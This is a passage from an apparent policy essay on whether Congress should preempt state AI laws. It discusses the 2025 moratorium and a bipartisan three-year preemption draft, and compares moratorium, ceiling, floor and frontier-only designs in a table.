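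Congress's record is the main reason to doubt the premise. It has debated a general privacy law for years without passing one, while many states have passed their own. When Republicans were trying to use the defense bill to preempt state AI laws, the Institute for Law & AI thought the negotiations would most likely produce nothing. AI Frontiers adds that even tobacco companies, when they wanted to escape state regulation in 1965, realized they would have to accept a federal rule requiring warning labels. The 2025 moratorium offered less federal regulation than those labels.

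The Obernolte–Trahan draft shows that members of both parties can at least write a federal replacement for state laws. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group says the plan does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The three-year limit on preemption would reduce the damage from weak federal rules, since states could act again once it expired, but it would also give companies only three years of the certainty they are asking for.

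Sanders and Schneier argue that preemption does not have to be a partisan fight. Vice President J.D. Vance has defended it as a way to keep "progressive" states from controlling AI's future, but Sanders and Schneier point out that a Republican, Blackburn, led the effort to defeat the moratorium. The votes support them on the moratorium, but they are less persuasive against a strong federal law, which could protect consumers in every state.

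### Four designs compared

Different kinds of preemption depend on different premises. A moratorium works only if older laws are good enough for as long as it lasts, while a ceiling requires Congress to write a good rule the first time. A floor depends on neither condition, but it does the least to reduce the patchwork of state laws. Preemption limited to frontier models applies the federal rule where state differences would be hardest to manage.

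| Design | State rules on AI in hiring | State rules on frontier models | What states can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, as in 2025 | Unenforceable if they single out AI | Unenforceable | Apply general laws, such as bans on discrimination |
| Ceiling on both subjects | Lose any duty beyond the federal one | Lose any duty beyond the federal one | Act on subjects the federal law leaves alone |
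| Floor on both subjects | Survive if they meet or exceed the federal minimum | Survive on the same terms | Add stricter duties |
| Preemption limited to frontier models | Survive | Give way to the federal rule | Regulate how people and companies use AI |

The last design comes closest to what the patchwork argument can justify. It would spare developers conflicting demands on a single model and leave in place the hiring rules, whose duties overlap and whose extra cost is manageable. The Institute for Law & AI makes a related case for preempting narrow categories of state law one at a time, which would let Congress judge each separately.

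The weakness of preempting state frontier laws is that it removes the state laws on the most dangerous systems. If Congress replaced California's disclosure duties with weaker ones, people in every state would lose information that developers must now publish. Preemption only makes sense if the federal rule is at least as strong or the preemption has a short time limit.

Hubbard does not endorse any of the four in her published work. The *Roadmap*, by Allen, Hubbard and others, divides work between government agencies by separating present harms from emerging capabilities. That split resembles the one between uses of AI and frontier models, but it does not show that Hubbard wants Congress to take one half and leave the other to the states.
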